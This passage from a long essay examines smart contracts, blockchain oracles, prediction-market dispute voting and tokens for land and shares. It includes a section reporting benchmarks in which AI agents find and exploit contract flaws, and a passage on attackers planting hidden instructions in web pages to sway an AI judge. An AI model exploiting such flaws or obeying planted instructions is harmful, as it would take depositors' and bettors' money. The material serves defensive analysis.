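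Writing exact rules is a bigger difficulty, because "don't cheat the depositors" is harder to formalise than "hold at least 1,000". If the rule values assets at their listed price, the agent could swap good coins for obscure ones that are listed at 1,000 but that nobody will buy. The proof would still be valid, but the depositors would lose their money. Omohundro proposes that AI systems translate manuals and textbooks into formal rules, but somebody would have to check the translation, and most depositors couldn't.

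To keep anyone from bypassing the checker, Omohundro would run it on secure hardware or a blockchain. A blockchain works well for assets that exist only on it, because they can move only through the ledger. But whoever has a police drone may be able to replace the part that checks for proofs. Omohundro accepts that provable contracts have to be tied into the legal system, so his plan can't protect owners from a government that has taken over that system.

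### When the code is wrong

For assets that stay on the ledger, the most serious danger is a mistake in the program. In November 2025 someone withdrew more than $120 million of other users' money from Balancer, a trading application, by exploiting an error in how its contracts rounded numbers. The thief didn't need anyone's private key, because the nodes ran the program as written and the error let the withdrawals through.

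Smart contracts are unusually exposed to attack because they hold money directly, anyone can use them at any time, and nobody can reverse a completed payment. Developers also publish the contracts' source code so that users can see what they are trusting. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) points out that attackers can now give this code to an AI system, and that safeguards built into commercial models don't help when attackers run their own models. It adds that AI-assisted attacks have begun to appear outside the laboratory.

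Late in 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, measured how much AI agents could steal from smart contracts. They collected 405 contracts that real attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025 and rebuilt each one on a private copy of its blockchain, so no real money was at risk. An agent had an hour to find the flaw in a contract and profit from it. With eight tries per contract, ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts and took a simulated $550.1 million.

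The models might have read about many of these thefts in training. On the 34 contracts that attackers robbed after the models' training data ended, the three best models together succeeded on 19, worth up to $4.6 million. Xiao and colleagues report that takings doubled every 1.3 months, but this trend depends heavily on a few large cases, as two of the 19 contracts accounted for 92 per cent of the total. They also conclude that current agents could have carried out more than half of 2025's blockchain exploits unaided. This is an overstatement, because they excluded thefts that relied on stolen keys or on tricking people.

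The researchers then ran two models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both models found the same two new flaws, worth $3,694 in all. Searching all the contracts with one of the models cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, which leaves a profit of about $109 per flaw. That profit is small, but the researchers expect costs to keep falling. They couldn't reach the developers of either contract. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money in one contract. A real attacker took about $1,000 from the other contract four days after the agent had found the flaw.

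### Can AI find the bugs first?

The same skill can help defenders if they use it before thieves do. *EVMbench*, a set of tests from OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, measures both attack and defence. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), the tests use 117 serious flaws from 40 professional or competitive audits. Agents have to find the flaws, repair them without breaking the contract, or use them to drain a test copy. The best model at draining, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 71.0 per cent, up from 33.3 per cent for a model released about six months earlier. Scores for defence were lower. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* gives the best results from the first version as 45.6 per cent for finding flaws and 41.5 per cent for repairing them. OpenAI's explanation is plausible: an agent told to drain a contract has a clear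 goal and keeps going until it succeeds, while one told to audit a contract sometimes stops after the first flaw.

These scores may be too high. The audit firm OpenZeppelin (2026) argued that the models had probably seen many of the audit reports in training, and that at least four of the supposedly serious flaws couldn't be exploited. OpenZeppelin sells audits and so has an interest in the answer, but it explained why each of the four attacks fails.

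*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) used a stricter test, built from 22 real thefts that took place after every tested model had been released. The best agent identified 65 per cent of the flaws, but when five agents tried to turn each flaw into a profitable theft, all 110 attempts failed. Xiao and colleagues' best model had succeeded on 13 of 20 contracts that were new to it. The set-ups may explain part of the gap, because Xiao's agents started with a million coins and a tool for finding good trades, while Peng's had to gather what they needed themselves. Peng and colleagues ran their tests in February and March 2026, and stronger models have come out since, so their result describes the agents available then.

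Later work shows how much the software around a model matters. *EvoPoC* (2026) pairs a language model with an organised store of knowledge about exploits. Every model tried with it succeeded on more than 78 per cent of known cases, and the best on 89.8 per cent, with simulated takings of over $86 million. These were past thefts, so the models may have done better because their training data included them. *CyberChainBench* (2026) covers 541 real incidents on nine blockchains and finds that tools make agents much better at detecting and exploiting flaws, but that repairing them remains unsolved.

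Defenders can act first by scanning a contract before launch at the same $1.22 a run. A thousand runs would cost about 0.12 per cent of a $1 million deposit. But in Peng's wider test on the EVMbench flaws, the best agent caught only 47.5 per cent. If a contract has four flaws and a scan catches each independently with that probability, the chance of catching all four is 5 per cent, and a thief needs only one. In practice a thief with the same model will tend to miss the same flaws, so the scan protects better than this figure suggests, at least until a better model comes out. Peng and colleagues recommend using agents to screen for common errors and leaving the rest to human auditors. Two of the three researchers are connected with BlockSec, a security firm, but their figures support the advice.

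Outside the benchmarks, AI is finding more real bugs and producing more false alarms. Ng (2026) writes in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* that submissions to Immunefi, which pays independent researchers for reporting flaws, were 136 per cent higher in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier. Its rival HackenProof was receiving about 6,100 reports a month, and AI sorted 70 per cent of them without human help. The developers of one program for the Solana blockchain now require researchers to destroy a coin with each report they want considered for a reward.

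Formal verification could help defenders more than better scanning would, because a proof covers every possible input, including those an auditor might not check. For Ana's loan, a developer could try to prove that nobody can take her tokens while they are worth more than 120 per cent of the debt. As with Omohundro's plan, the proof guarantees only the statement it proves. A proof that treats amounts as exact fractions could miss a rounding error like Balancer's, and no proof about the program can show that the price it received was correct. Neither Xiao's tests nor EVMbench compares verified contracts with others, so the size of the benefit is unknown. It should be greatest for short programs with simple rules, such as an escrow or a basic loan.

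On present evidence, attackers have the advantage against running contracts that nobody maintains. They can try each new model on the old code, and the people who wrote it may be gone. A well-funded team with a simple contract is in a much better position before launch, when nobody has deposited money and the team can scan the code, hire auditors and prove the important parts correct.

After launch, the team can repair a flaw only if somebody has the power to change the contract. Many projects keep a key that allows this, and whoever has it may be able to rewrite the rules and take the deposits. Mike Blank of the blockchain firm R3 told Ng that the real difference will be between systems where a stolen key can drain everything and systems where it can only pause operations. A pause key is safer, but it can't repair anything, and whoever holds it can keep Ana from her own tokens. Another compromise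 is to delay every change by thirty days so that depositors who dislike it can leave first, but this also gives thieves thirty days to exploit a flaw before an urgent repair takes effect.

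## How contracts learn facts about the outside world

Even if audits and proofs remove every bug from a contract, it will still do the wrong thing if someone gives it false information. The loan contract sells Ana's tokens when the oracle reports that their value has fallen to 120 per cent of her debt. Suppose she owes $100 and her tokens are worth $150, but the oracle reports $105. Anyone can then pay off her debt and take all the tokens without her key, making a profit of $50.

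### Why the nodes can't look

Every node runs the contract separately. If the contract could fetch a price from a website, one node might receive $150 and another, a second later, $149, and their copies of the ledger would no longer match. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) gives this as the reason contracts can't call outside services. A delivery or a death leaves no trace on the ledger, so somebody has to report it in a signed transaction. The nodes can check who signed the report but not whether it is true.

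*A Study of Blockchain Oracles* (2020) points out that an oracle is the layer that queries data sources, checks them and passes the answer on, rather than the source itself. A contract can therefore receive false data from a dishonest or hacked oracle, or from an honest one that relays false data from a bad source.

### One signed source

In the simplest design, the contract stores a data company's public key and accepts any price with a matching signature. This is fast and cheap, but anyone who has the company's private key can set the price. In July 2026 an attacker drained a vault at Ostium, a platform for betting on the prices of shares, currencies and commodities. Protos' *More oracle exploits as Ostium loses over $20M* reports that the attacker had probably stolen the oracle's signing key, and used self-signed prices to open trades and close them immediately at a profit. Ostium put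 the loss at $23.75 million and paused trading, according to SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026). Traders' own collateral was in separate contracts and was unaffected.

Ordinary mistakes can do similar damage. In February 2026 the lending platform Moonwell briefly valued the token cbETH at $1.12 instead of about $2,200, which left it with $1.8 million of bad debt. According to Protos' *DeFi exploiter targets lending protocols with oracle tricks*, an AI model had co-written the faulty code change. Another lender, Ploutos Money, used bitcoin's price for a token worth one dollar, and someone borrowed 187 ether against eight of those tokens.

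Some facts have only one recognised source. If Ana wants a contract to pay her daughter when Ana dies, the obvious oracle is the registrar who signs death certificates, an official of the government she may be trying not to depend on. The contract can limit the harm from a false certificate by being able to pay nobody but the daughter. She would then receive the coin too early, but the registrar would not receive it.

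### Many reporters, and the price of a lie

Many sources can report a price, so a contract can use the median, which is the middle value when the reports are sorted. Suppose 21 sources report the price of Ana's tokens, and the honest reports fall between $149 and $151. If ten sources falsely report $1, the median is the lowest honest report, about $149, but if eleven do, the median is $1.

Suppose each reporter has locked up $1 million, which the contract confiscates for a false report. The eleven liars would lose $11 million between them, so a thief would have to pay them at least that much. The oracle is safe as long as the thief can gain less than $11 million from a false price. In general, an oracle is safe when corrupting its report costs more than a thief can gain from it.

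This condition can fail even if the oracle doesn't change. Suppose a thief could at first steal $5 million from lenders by getting the oracle to report a false price. The oracle works well, more lenders adopt it, and the amount at risk grows to $50 million. A thief can now offer eleven reporters $2 million each and keep $28 million. To make such a bribe unprofitable, each reporter would have to lock up more than $50 million ÷ 11, or about $4.5 million. Across all the reporters, that comes to roughly $95 million in stakes to protect $50 million in loans. At a 5 per cent annual return, the reporters would want nearly $5 million a year in fees. Nobody can easily know how much a false price could earn a thief, either, because anyone can write a new contract that uses the same price or bet on it elsewhere.

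The sum above assumes that every liar gets caught. *SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that let AI agents trade with one another, gives a formula that drops this assumption. It applies to the repair of Ana's roof, where somebody has to certify that Ben did the work. A single evaluator without a bond risks only his future fees, and someone using a new identity has almost none to lose, however expensive the roof. The alternative is to pick evaluators at random from people who have each posted a bond b, and to require t approvals. If a liar loses his bond with probability q, a false approval worth g doesn't pay when b exceeds g/(tq). With a $1,000 fee, four approvals and an 80 per cent chance of punishment, each bond has to exceed $312.50.

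Reporters must put up very large stakes when lies are hard to detect. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) uses the example of an oracle that reports the carbon in a hectare of soil. A reporter who overstates the carbon by 20 per cent gains $483. Measurements vary so much that a test which wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest reports catches only 7.7 per cent of these false ones. Lying therefore raises the risk of punishment by 2.7 percentage points, so the stake has to be about 37 times the gain, or $17,785. If all eight reporters add the same amount to their figures, comparing the figures doesn't reveal the overstatement.

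### True reports of a rigged price

A thief can manipulate the price that an oracle reports to a contract without tampering with the oracle itself. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg did this to Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform run by smart contracts. He built up a position there that gained value as the platform's token, MNGO, rose, then drove up the token's price on other exchanges. The oracle reported the higher price, and he borrowed about $110 million against his apparent gains.

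Prosecutors charged him in January 2023, and a jury convicted him in April 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. A federal judge overturned all three convictions on 23 May 2025 (TRM Labs, *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*). Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district and had not shown the material misrepresentation needed for wire fraud. The judge acquitted him of wire fraud. The government was left to decide whether to prosecute the other two charges again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025).

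The ruling doesn't establish that anything the code allows is lawful. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the court judged the trading on other exchanges by its effect on the wider market, regardless of what Mango's software permitted. Still, Mango's depositors had relied on code to protect them. After it failed, the criminal case took about fifteen months to go from charges to verdict, and the judge overturned that verdict a year later.

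An attacker can corrupt an oracle's price by buying the reporters or by moving the market they watch, so the cost of an attack is whichever is cheaper. For a rarely traded token, moving the market can cost very little. In September 2026 an attacker rigged a small trading pool for NSTR, the token of the lending platform Nostra, and the oracle's price rose to about 8,306 times the real one within eleven minutes. Rekt's *Nostra* (2026) cites one reconstruction in which collateral worth about $421 was enough to borrow roughly $3.5 million. Requiring larger stakes from the reporters wouldn't have helped, because the attack didn't need them to lie. The oracle had blended the rigged quote with a clean one instead of rejecting quotes that were so far apart. Taking the median wouldn't have helped either, because the median of two quotes is their average.

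A contract could reject any price that moves more than 20 per cent in an hour, which would block a jump like NSTR's. But in a real crash, the same rule would make the contract keep using the old price while Ben's collateral became worthless.

### Putting facts to a vote

Many agreements depend on facts that have no price feed, such as whether two governments have signed a deal. Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on such questions, settles them through an oracle called UMA. Anyone can propose an answer by posting a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within a set period, between two hours and two days, the answer becomes final. If somebody objects and posts an equal bond, holders of UMA's token can vote, and those who have staked more tokens get more weight. Voters in the minority pay a penalty.

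This is cheap because most answers never go to a vote, but it depends on somebody objecting. Breidenbach and Juels (2026), in *Resilient Alerting Protocols for Blockchains*, point out that an attacker can often bribe the watchers to stay silent at little cost. They propose a protocol in which the necessary bribe grows in proportion to the number of watchers. (Both work with Chainlink Labs, which builds a competing oracle.)

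Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, apply the cost condition to the vote. An attacker needs 65 per cent of the voting stake, so a market where a false result could gain $6.5 million needs at least $10 million of stake behind the vote. The same $10 million can't fully back two such markets at once. Liu and colleagues estimated the possible gain as the money riding on each disputed market. In 24 of 3,029 markets, that amount exceeded all the stake that UMA's voters had at the time. These are under 1 per cent of the markets, but they tend to be the ones most worth attacking.

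Even the other markets are less safe than the condition suggests, because it assumes that a successful liar loses his stake. UMA's rules treat the winning vote as correct by definition, so a lying majority keeps its stake and the honest minority pays the penalty. The main deterrent is the majority's fear that a scandal will reduce the value of its tokens. Someone who controls the vote with $6.5 million of tokens and gains $2 million from a false result still profits unless the tokens lose at least about 31 per cent of their value.

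In March 2025 a Polymarket question with $7 million in trades asked whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. CoinDesk (2025) reports that the price of "yes" rose from 9 to 100 per cent in a day and the market settled as "yes", although the two countries had reached no official agreement. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* reports that one holder allegedly used three accounts to cast 5 million tokens, about a quarter of the votes on the outcome. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* records that Polymarket acknowledged the result went against its users' expectations but refused refunds. A quarter of the votes isn't enough to win, so other voters must have voted the same way. Some may have believed the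 answer, but voters are also penalised for being in the minority, which gives them a reason to follow a large holder they expect to win.

A bigger dispute that summer had no clear right answer. People had traded over $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. He came to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. UMA's voters decided that this wasn't a suit, and its co-founder rejected claims of manipulation (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026, *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*). In 2026 the company Strategy sold some bitcoin just before a deadline and disclosed the sale the day after. Voters then had to choose between the date of the sale and the date of its confirmation, as Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* describes. Stakes can't settle questions like these,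 because nobody can punish a wrong answer without first deciding which answer is right.

The voters are also few, and some have bets of their own. A Wall Street Journal analysis, in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, found that the ten largest wallets held more than half the votes in most disputes. In nearly one dispute in five over the past year, at least one voter had money on the result. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and blamed the complaints on traders who had lost. The figures show that some voters had an opportunity to cheat, but they don't prove fraud. Many disputes are also harmless. In 54 per cent of the 3,323 votes that Liu and colleagues examined, voters decided that somebody had proposed an answer too early. Still, some losing bettors have sued. A lawsuit described by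 Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, alleges that Polymarket's way of establishing the truth can be manipulated.

Liu and colleagues would protect the vote by adding what is in effect a court of appeal. After a vote, anyone could post a bond and appeal the result to a more trusted reviewer, who could confiscate the stakes of those who voted for a false answer and use them to compensate the losers. Their proof that cheating doesn't pay assumes that someone appeals every manipulated result and that the reviewer always decides correctly.

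### Signed sensors and web pages

A manufacturer can reduce the need for human reporters by building a private key into a sensor. A crate of vaccine might contain a thermometer that signs a reading every ten minutes, and a contract might pay the carrier only if every reading is below 8°C. The signatures prevent anyone from editing the readings later, but a driver could still move the thermometer to a fridge while the vaccine got warm.

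A saved copy of a web page can't prove to a contract what the website sent. When Ana opens her bank's website, she and the bank share the secret keys that protect the connection, so she could use those keys to forge a page. Web-proof systems let a second party hold part of Ana's key until she has committed to the data she received. She can then prove that the bank's page showed a balance above $10,000 without revealing the rest. The contract still depends on the second party not helping Ana cheat, and on the website being accurate. If a courier's website wrongly lists a parcel as delivered, a valid proof of that page will still release the payment.

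### AI reporters and judges

AI systems can read evidence and apply written rules far more cheaply than people can. Kota cites an experimental UMA system that was about 90 per cent accurate and cost half a cent per question. Another system, from Chainlink Labs, got 99.7 per cent of sports questions right but only 84 to 85 per cent of questions on politics and cryptocurrency.

Kota tested whether several models are more accurate than one. Three models received the same search results for 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market whose staff had already settled them. A vote weighted by each model's confidence was right 83.43 per cent of the time, one percentage point better than the best single model. Three models that were each right 82 per cent of the time and made their mistakes independently would reach about 91 per cent by majority vote, but these three often failed on the same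 questions. When they debated, accuracy fell to about 76 per cent because confident wrong answers led other models to abandon correct ones.

When all three models agreed with high confidence, they were right 97.87 per cent of the time, or about 12 mistakes in 559 answers. These answers covered 47 per cent of the questions, and Kota would send the rest to people. Much stronger models are available now, so these scores are probably out of date. But newer models may still make the same mistakes as each other, because they learn from similar data and would read the same search results.

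Consistency is a better argument for AI judges. Wen and colleagues asked five models to decide 259 disputed Polymarket questions using only information from before UMA's decision. The best model matched UMA's ruling 89.58 per cent of the time, and another gave the same answer in all three runs on 96.14 per cent of the questions. An AI judge also has no bet on the result, unlike some of UMA's voters. But the 89.58 per cent figure measures agreement with UMA, so if a large holder bought a result, a model that agreed with that result would count as correct.

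A consistent judge also makes attacks easier to test in advance. An attacker who knows which model will decide can run a copy and try out forged news stories, or pages with hidden instructions to the model, until one changes the answer. He can then publish that page for the real judge to find. Adding more models doesn't help much if they all use the search engine that returns it.

The operator of the AI judge has an easier way to cheat. Running a large model on every node would cost too much, so the operator runs it elsewhere and signs the answer. The operator can change the instructions, the model or the search results, or sign a different answer. If the model's weights, the instructions and the evidence are all public, others can repeat the run and object if their answer differs, but repeating the run won't reveal forged evidence. If the people who direct the automated police in Ana's town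 also run the AI judge, her contract gives her little protection from them.

### How much redundancy helps

An oracle brings back the trusted judge that the smart contract was meant to replace. Projects that rely on oracles often accept this without looking into it much. *How DeFi Protocols Choose Oracle Providers* (2025) surveyed 31 lending, trading and similar projects, and 25 called their oracle's reporters trustworthy or very trustworthy. Yet 12 of the 31 didn't know who the reporters were, and only four expected the oracle's provider to cover losses from a false report.

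Using several reporters can make this trust much safer if they fail independently. If each of 21 reporters has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that a majority are corrupt is less than two in a million. But if they all copy one exchange, or one government can give them all orders, the other 20 add almost no protection. Reporters in different countries who use different sources give more protection than a larger group of similar ones.

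The only way to avoid relying on outside reports completely is to write terms that depend on nothing outside the ledger. Ana's loan could ignore the token price and give Ben the tokens if she hasn't repaid $100 by 1 June. The nodes can check whether the payment arrived and, closely enough, whether the date has passed. But Ben would then bear the whole risk that the tokens' value falls below $100, so he would lend less against them or charge more. If Ana paid a day late, she would lose $150 of tokens over a $100 debt.

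## Tokens that stand for land, shares and goods

Ana's loan needs no outside reports because the collateral and the repayment are both on the ledger. Most of what people own exists outside the ledger, so a house, a company or a dollar in a bank can be recorded on it only as a token, an entry that stands for the asset. Somebody outside the ledger has to treat the token's holder as the owner. For a dollar token, that is the issuer, the company that promises to exchange it for a dollar. For a share, it is the company that pays the dividends, and for a house, it is a registry, a court and sometimes the police.

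### Moving the token and moving the thing

Abadi and Brunnermeier (2018), in *Blockchain Economics*, distinguish transferring ownership from transferring possession. In their usage, the owner of a house is the person named on the deed and the possessor is the person who lives there. If someone sells a car as a token, validators can move the token to the buyer, but they can't check whether she has the car. The buyer of a tokenised share owns the future dividends, but someone has to make the company pay them.

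The key to a house token gives Ana possession, in Hodgson's sense, of the token only. Whether she also gets the house depends on the people who enforce claims to houses, and they can choose which ledger entries to honour. Abadi and Brunnermeier therefore want to know why a country's titles are insecure before anyone recommends a blockchain. A shared ledger could help if officials are slow and bad at keeping records, but Abadi and Brunnermeier call it useless when the government refuses to enforce some people's claims, except that a public record may make the refusal easier to see.

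A fork gives the enforcer even more power. When a ledger splits, a bitcoin holder has coins on both branches, but there is still only one house. If the branches list different owners, the police can uphold only one claim. Abadi and Brunnermeier prove that in their model there is always an equilibrium in which everyone uses the branch the enforcer prefers. The enforcer only has to announce that it will ignore the other branch, because nobody will pay for a title that the police won't uphold. The proof doesn't show that this outcome will always occur.

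Adding validators doesn't protect land from a government that wants to seize it. In preliminary slides from March 2018, Abadi and Brunnermeier modelled a government that bribes record-keepers to erase the titles to land it wants, and found that the number of record-keepers didn't affect the outcome. The model assumes that record-keepers can write anything, which is too pessimistic for a ledger whose nodes reject unsigned transfers. But a government that controls the police can ignore an owner's title without erasing it.

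Abadi and Brunnermeier also find that having one body both keep the records and enforce them is often cheaper. The body risks losing its future fees if it cheats at either job, so the same fees give it a reason to do both honestly. This works only if customers can leave, as they can with a bank. It doesn't work for a police force that protects land, because owners can't move their land to a better force's territory.

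### Why a registry is more than a list

Arruñada (2020) argues in *Prospects of Blockchain in Contract and Property* that storing titles is the easy part of a registry's job, and that Abadi and Brunnermeier misuse the words "ownership" and "possession". In his view, a ledger records only a contract right to a house. If Ben sells Ana his house, the contract binds Ben, but not the bank that has a mortgage on the house or Carol, who bought the same house from him last week.

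Someone impartial has to turn Ana's claim into a right that binds strangers too. A court can do this, and so can a land registry like those in England, Germany and Australia. Before entering Ana as the owner, the registrar looks for rights that conflict with the sale and makes sure the sale doesn't override them without their holders' consent. Arruñada calls this "purging". The ledger can prove that Carol's contract came first, but it can't show a right that nobody recorded.

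In theory, a ledger could replace the registrar. Every right over every house would be a token, and a sale would need a signature from each person whose rights it affected. Arruñada sees two main obstacles. The law would have to limit rights to a short list that programmers could code, and refuse to recognise any right outside the ledger. Everybody would also have to guard their own cryptographic keys and judge each proposed sale themselves. A homeowner who loses her key can at least show that she lives in the house, but a lender who loses the key to a mortgage has no physical evidence of the right. Most people who trade cryptocurrency already rely on exchanges and wallet services, and Arruñada expects them to be even less willing to look after the title to a house alone.

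Bechtold and colleagues think people can create property rights in code. Such rights mostly avoid these difficulties, because the assets they cover exist on the ledger.

### When the ledger and the law disagree

Schuster argues in *Cloud Crypto Land* (2021) that the ledger for any token that stands for an outside asset will eventually list one owner while the courts recognise another. All legal systems refuse to uphold some transfers, such as those a seller made under duress or because of fraud. Nobody can write all these exceptions into code, because they depend on vague standards that judges apply case by case.

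The ledger's designers can respond by letting a court, or someone who obeys the court, reverse transfers. Schuster calls this a government backdoor and thinks it defeats the purpose of a blockchain, because the system again depends on a trusted party and an ordinary database would do the same job more cheaply. He calculates that the UK Land Registry tracks about £6 trillion of land at an annual cost of 0.006 per cent of the land's value.

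The alternative is to let the ledger's record of ownership diverge from legal ownership. Each later buyer can then inherit an earlier defect. If one transfer in a thousand is legally void, a token that has changed hands fifty times has about a 5 per cent chance of a void transfer in its history. Schuster expects people to stop relying on such a ledger.

New laws can narrow the gap. *SoK of RWA Tokenization* (2026), a survey of tokens for "real-world assets", describes Liechtenstein's approach, which treats a token as a container for the right it represents. It also describes rules that treat control of a private key like physical possession, so that an honest buyer gets good title even if the seller stole the token. These rules stop defects in title from accumulating, but the theft victim can no longer recover the asset from the buyer. Where the law doesn't link the token ledger to the land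 register, a stolen key can cause what the survey calls a legal fork, in which the thief controls the token while the victim is still the registered owner of the land. The survey still recommends that courts be able to override the ledger.

Holders now own more than $180 billion of the dollar token USDT alone, although Schuster concluded that tokens for outside assets had no future. His dilemma has held up better than that prediction, because most issuers have accepted that their tokens depend on the law. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Asset Tokenization for Blockchain-Based Financial Infrastructure* (2026), from the University of Luxembourg, finds that tokens now handle functions such as transfers, pricing and redemption, while the core legal guarantees still come from contracts, custodians and compliance checks off the ledger. People evidently find a token useful even when they have to trust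 its issuer.

### How issuers keep control

USDT is a stablecoin, a token meant to stay worth one dollar. Its issuer, Tether, holds reserves and promises to redeem tokens for dollars. The smart contract that records everyone's balance also contains a blacklist, which Tether controls. When Ana sends a payment, the contract checks whether her address is on the list and, if it is, rejects the payment even though her signature is valid. Tether can also destroy the tokens at a blacklisted address and issue new ones to somebody else.

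The nodes' refusal to process an invalid transfer protected Ana from Mallory in her bitcoin payment, but with USDT the same refusal can shut her out of her own money. Every node that correctly runs the contract enforces Tether's decision, and nobody has to find Ana or learn her private key.

Islam's *Tether Freezes US$4.2B in USDT as Crime Crackdown Grows* reports that Tether disclosed in February 2026 that it had frozen about $4.2 billion in USDT over three years, or about 2.3 per cent of the supply, because of suspected links to crime. Tether can blacklist an address when authorities formally request it. On 23 April it froze another $344 million at two addresses in coordination with the US sanctions office, bringing the total to $4.4 billion (FXStreet's *Tether aids US law enforcement in freezing $344M in USDT* (2026)). DailyCoin's *Inside Tether's Freeze Machine* gives a higher total,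 $5.17 billion, and reports that 11.6 per cent was recovered.

Tether rarely removes an address from its blacklist. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a law firm's guide from 2026, reports that Tether has removed only 3.6 per cent of all the addresses it ever blacklisted. The guide counts 4,858 addresses blacklisted in twelve months, and reports that Tether destroyed more than half of the USDT frozen in 2025. These figures don't show how many freezes were mistakes, because removals should also be rare if most of the addresses belonged to criminals.

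USDC, a rival stablecoin from Circle, has a similar blacklist, and an address on it can neither send nor receive tokens. The total amount frozen is less clear. Whale Alert's *Tether froze $4.2B in USDT over 3 years* (2026) mentions about 5,700 blacklisted wallets holding $2.5 billion, but labels the figure "Elliptic/Circle", so it may cover more than one issuer.

Freezes also help victims. Whale Alert reports that Tether helped the US Department of Justice block $61 million connected to scams in which criminals win people's trust before persuading them to invest. The victims of the Coldcard thefts had no issuer to ask for a freeze. But an issuer that can return Ana's money after a theft can also take it on a government's orders. A government needs only one company's cooperation to freeze a hundred thousand addresses, whereas evicting that many families takes many officers who could refuse.

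Tokens for investment funds and company shares often have stricter controls. The contract may allow transfers only between addresses whose owners have passed the issuer's identity checks, rather than just blocking listed addresses. If Ana tries to pay Ben with such a token and he hasn't passed the checks, the transfer fails. She can't use the token as collateral in a lending contract either, unless the issuer has approved the contract's address. If the issuer later removes Ana from the approved list, perhaps because her country comes under sanctions, she can still see the token in her wallet but can't sell it.

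The issuer may also be able to cancel a token and replace it at a new address, which would help an investor who lost her key. Even an issuer with none of these powers could take away most of the token's value by refusing to redeem it or pay the dividends.

### An occupier who won't leave

Suppose Ben sells Ana the token that stands for the house he lives in. A smart contract swaps the token for her money in a single transaction, so neither of them can end up with both. Ana gets the token and Ben gets the money, but he refuses to move out.

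Ana's options depend on the token's legal status. If the law treats it as the title, she can show the ledger entry to a judge, get an order for possession and have officers remove Ben. Bitcoin Magazine argues, correctly, that police can enforce a blockchain record just as well as a deed. The ledger might even make her case easier to prove.

In another common arrangement, a company owns the house and the token represents all the shares in the company. The land register then lists the same company before and after the sale. As its new shareholder, Ana can appoint a director, who can sue Ben on the company's behalf. She still needs a court to accept that the token makes her the shareholder.

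If the law doesn't recognise the token at all, the land register still lists Ben as the owner. Ana can ask a court to make him transfer the house as he promised. But if he has already sold it to Carol through the registry, Carol will probably keep it. Ana will then have a claim for $300,000 against Ben, who may have spent the money.

In all of these cases, Ana needs someone to remove Ben from the house. If the police side with him, or take orders from someone who does, Ben will keep living there even though the ledger still lists Ana as the holder.

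A better contract would give Ben a reason to leave. It could hold back $30,000 of the price and pay Ana $3,000 of it for every month he stays. If living in the house is worth $2,000 a month to him, staying costs him $1,000 a month more than it is worth. After ten months the $30,000 is gone, and he can live there for nothing. The contract also needs an oracle to report whether he has left. And the deposit wouldn't move a squatter who had no part in the sale. (An electronic lock that opens only for the token's holder might help, if Ben can't replace it.)

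### What tokens do improve

In an ordinary sale, a lawyer or escrow agent often holds the money until the title has passed. A smart contract can exchange a token for money in seconds, at any hour, without either side having to trust the other or an agent. A house sale still takes longer than that, because a registrar has to look for conflicting rights. If the issuer of a share or fund has already checked both investors, transferring the token can complete most of the sale.

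Tokens can also let more people invest in an asset. An issuer can divide a $300,000 house into 3,000 tokens and sell each for $100. A manager then has to find a tenant, collect the rent and share it among the investors. Each investor depends on the manager's honesty, and someone with $100 at stake has little reason to sue.

The land registry of Georgia, in the Caucasus, used a blockchain for auditing. Arruñada explains that the country's constitutional court had removed the legal presumption that the register was accurate. To make the register more trustworthy, the registry began publishing hashes of its title certificates on the Bitcoin ledger. If an official later alters a certificate secretly, it will no longer match the published hash, and anyone who has the original can prove that it is the older version. But the hash can't show that the original was correct or make the registry restore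 it.

Other early pilots also left the existing registries in charge. According to the official report in Cook County, Illinois, the county's own record had to remain the only official one. Vermont's secretary of state said blockchains didn't solve any problem the state had. A Swedish project let buyers, sellers and banks work from the same information, but the land registry kept the power to review every sale. These pilots date from before 2020, and the technology has improved since. The registrars' objections were partly about cost and software, but Arruñada's point about conflicting rights doesn't depend on either.

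### What a surviving record is worth

Copies of land records could matter most when a government turns against some of its landowners. Szabo (1998) observes in *Secure Property Titles with Owner Authority* that oppressive or unstable regimes have often confiscated land by forging or destroying public records. He cites scholars who used phone books to help resettle people in Kosovo. His remedy, published ten years before Bitcoin, is a "property club", a group of servers that each keep a copy of every title.

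To transfer a title, the owner signs it over to the buyer's public key and sends the message to many servers. No group of servers can forge the owner's signature, but a quarter of them acting together can block the transfer. If servers break the rules, the honest ones can leave and start a new group with the old titles, much as a blockchain forks.

Szabo accepts that thugs can still take physical property by force, and says only that correct records will remain "a thorn in the side of usurping claimants". He calls the question of how to get people to respect the titles "beyond the scope of the current inquiry". He expects the thugs, mechanisms or informal agreements that enforce property to settle eventually on one version of the titles. Abadi and Brunnermeier proved a similar result about an enforcer and a fork twenty years later.

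The surviving record does not always favour the person who lost the land, either. Szabo allows squatters to set up a rival registry and argue that it matches actual conditions better than the old one. A usurper could do the same and fill his registry with the names of his supporters.

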